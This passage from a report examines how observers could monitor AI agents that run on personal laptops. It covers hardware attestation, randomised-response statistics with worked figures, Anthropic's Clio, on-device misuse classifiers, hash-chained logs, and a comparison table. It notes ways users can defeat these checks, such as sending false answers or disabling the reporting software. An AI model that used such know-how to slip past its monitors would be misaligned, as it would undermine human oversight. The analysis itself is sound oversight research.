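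Attestation is harder to rely on for personal laptops because their owners can refuse it. A bank could turn away devices that don't attest, but it would also exclude people with older computers or unusual software. The attacks on protected servers described earlier required physical access to the machine, which a laptop's owner always has.

### Counting misuse without identifying anyone

A company may want to know how common a problem is without learning who has it. In 1965, the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, a way to do this in surveys about embarrassing subjects.

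Suppose software on each of 10,000 laptops checks for attempted fraud, and a researcher wants to know how many laptops had a flagged session this week. Each laptop tosses a virtual coin. If it lands heads, the laptop sends the true answer. If it lands tails, the laptop tosses again and sends "yes" for heads or "no" for tails, whatever the truth. A laptop with a flagged session therefore sends "yes" 75% of the time, and a laptop without one does so 25% of the time.

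If a share π of the laptops had flagged sessions, the expected share of "yes" answers is λ = 0.25 + 0.5π, so the researcher can estimate π as 2λ − 0.5. If 2,600 of 10,000 laptops send "yes", the estimate of λ is 0.26 and the estimate of π is 2%.

The coin tosses make that estimate less precise. Its standard error is 2√(0.26 × 0.74 / 10,000), or about 0.88 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 3.7%. If every laptop had answered truthfully, the interval would have been 1.7% to 2.3%. With randomised answers from a million laptops, it would be 1.8% to 2.2%.

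A single laptop's answer is weak evidence of whether it had a flagged session. If the true rate is 2%, 200 of the 10,000 laptops had flagged sessions. About 150 of those sent "yes", but so did about 2,450 of the other 9,800. A laptop that sent "yes" therefore has only a 5.8% chance of having had a flagged session. An investigator who searched all 2,600 laptops that sent "yes" would also miss about 50 others that had flagged sessions.

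This protection can fail if the laptop tosses new coins for each answer. Over 20 weeks, a laptop with flagged sessions every week will send "yes" about 15 times, while a laptop with none will do so about five times. Fifteen "yes" answers in 20 weeks are about 59,000 times more likely from the flagged laptop. The software can avoid this by storing its randomised answer and sending the same one each time.

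Google has used a version of randomised response to gather statistics from Chrome, and Apple has used related methods to learn which emoji are popular. Neither company appears to use these methods to count misuse of local models. Rare misuse would be hard to count this way. If one laptop in 10,000 were involved, a researcher would need about 300 million laptops to estimate the rate to within 0.01 percentage points, a margin as large as the rate itself. The estimate would also count the classifier's mistakes as misuse. The group with 200 laptops could also change the software to always send "no".

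Randomised response works better for finding faults in a product, because users have less reason to cheat. Suppose 5,000 parents use the recruitment app that may reject babysitters with foreign names, and each has six equally qualified applicants, one with a foreign name. A fair app should rank that applicant first for about 16.7% of parents. If the app does so for only 5%, randomised response would give its maker an estimate of about 5%, give or take 2.5 percentage points. The maker could discover the bias without learning whom any parent considered, and the period for reporting the incident could then begin. However, the app would have to guess which names are foreign, which is itself sensitive information.

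### Clio and the data it starts from

Anthropic already analyses conversations in aggregate with Clio. A model extracts features, such as the topic, from each conversation, and Clio groups similar conversations. The model then writes a title and summary for each group, with instructions to leave out personal details. Clio discards groups that are too small, since a group of one or two people could reveal who they are. In Anthropic's own test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the known mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

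Clio starts with full conversations on Anthropic's servers, so it limits what the company's analysts read but not what the company holds. Holding the conversations also makes Clio useful against misuse, because authorised staff can trace a suspicious group of conversations back to the accounts involved, as they did with the accounts asking for search-engine keywords. Randomised response rules out this tracing by design. Clio does not cover sessions that run entirely on a laptop, because they never reach Anthropic's servers.

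A local version might have each laptop summarise its own sessions and send only the summaries. Thousands of summaries reading "polite reminder to pay an invoice" would be useless for detecting the payment-reminder fraud. The bank account number would connect the 200 laptops, but sending it would reveal whom people do business with. Hashing the number first would hardly help, since a computer can quickly hash every possible account number and look for a match.

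Cryptographers have designed systems in which a server can read a value only after enough devices have sent the same one. With a threshold of 100 laptops, the server could read the fraudsters' account number without reading any individual's private account number. However, it could also read the account number of any honest company with 100 clerks who send reminders. The fraudsters would also have to leave the reporting software running on their own machines, and they have strong reasons to turn it off.

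Chan and colleagues suggest varying how much detail people can get from logs that a company already has. Most people would see only totals, possibly with added noise to protect individuals. Others could run approved searches, or request particular records for a compelling reason. An independent adjudicator might have to approve access to records that identify someone. They also mention data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide how others may use the data. These rules could apply to a log on a laptop, but only if its owner could be required to give others access.

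### Misuse classifiers on the device

A provider could also install the misuse classifier itself on the laptop, where it can read everything without sending the text anywhere. Apple's guardrails already work this way, and Meta has released a version of its Llama Guard classifier small enough to run on a phone.

A false alarm is a small nuisance if the classifier only blocks a reply, but it matters more if the classifier reports the user to the provider. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000 and reports every flag. Someone who runs ten sessions a day can expect about 3.7 false reports a year and has a 97% chance of at least one.

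The software could wait for ten flags before reporting anyone. If false flags were independent, about 0.4% of innocent users would still reach ten in a year, or 440,000 people out of 100 million. But they probably aren't independent, because a nurse who asks about overdoses or a security tester who studies malware will do so repeatedly. The false reports would therefore fall mostly on people whose honest work resembles misuse.

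The classifier is harder to keep up to date on a device than on a server. The provider can send out a new version, but it doesn't see local users' prompts, so it has to learn about new ways to evade the classifier from other sources, such as prompts sent to its hosted models. Laptops that are offline, or whose owners refuse updates, keep the old version.

With a local log, a new classifier could scan the last 30 days of sessions on the laptop, much as a provider can search 30 days of retained traffic. A hash chain with checksums stored off the device would show whether anyone had removed sessions before the scan. The drawback is that the laptop would hold a month of conversations that malware could steal.

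Whom the classifier protects depends largely on who gets its alerts. Apple's guardrails alert nobody outside the device, so a determined user can try again. On company laptops, Defender can notify the employer. Burgerhout reports that Defender's runtime protection for local agents is now generally available on Windows to customers with Defender for Endpoint Plan 2. It mainly protects users from attacks on their agents, so employees have less reason to disable it than they would a tool that detects their own misconduct. Sending alerts to the provider or the police would turn the classifier into client-side scanning and raise the same objections as Apple's photo scanner.

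### The designs against the five losses

When an agent moves to the device, observers lose content, linkage, retention, integrity and response. The table compares what each design can restore.

| Design | Status for local agents | Content | Linkage | Retention | Integrity | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System log with a separate agent account | Partly in preview on Windows | Actions, usually without prompts | Only if an employer collects the logs | Depends on the device's settings | Agent can't edit it, but an administrator can clear it | None |
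| Hash chain with outside checksums | Possible, but not standard | None leaves the device | None | Reveals deletion but can't prevent it | Reveals later changes | None |
| Hardware attestation | In use for device security, not agent logs | None | None | None | Shows which software started | A service can refuse the device |
| Randomised response | In use for other statistics | None | Totals only | Totals only | Users can send false answers | Developer can fix a faulty product |
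| Clio | In use, for hosted conversations only | Full text, already on the server | Across accounts | Set by the provider | Provider has its own copy | Provider can suspend accounts |
| Classifier that alerts nobody outside the device | In use on Apple devices | Checked on the device | None | None | Protected by the operating system | Blocks the reply |
| Classifier that alerts the employer | In use for some agents on Windows | Details of the alert | Across the employer's devices | Set by the employer | Employer has a copy of the alert | Employer can block the action |

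Linking records is the hardest capability to restore on personal devices. Clio restores it fully only because Anthropic already has the conversations. The other designs either keep each laptop's records separate or reduce them to totals.

An employer can combine several of the designs on laptops it manages by giving each agent its own account, having a system service write the log, collecting a checksum every ten minutes and asking for the log itself only after an alert. The employer would then hold far less of its staff's text than Uber does with its 13 months of records. But it could not search past sessions for attacks that raised no alert, unless the search ran on the laptops.

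On a personal laptop, all these designs need the owner's cooperation. An honest owner may have good reason to cooperate, because a log with checksums stored off the device could help her show that her agent didn't send a threatening message. But if courts or banks came to expect such logs, people who kept none for privacy would start to look as if they were hiding a crime.
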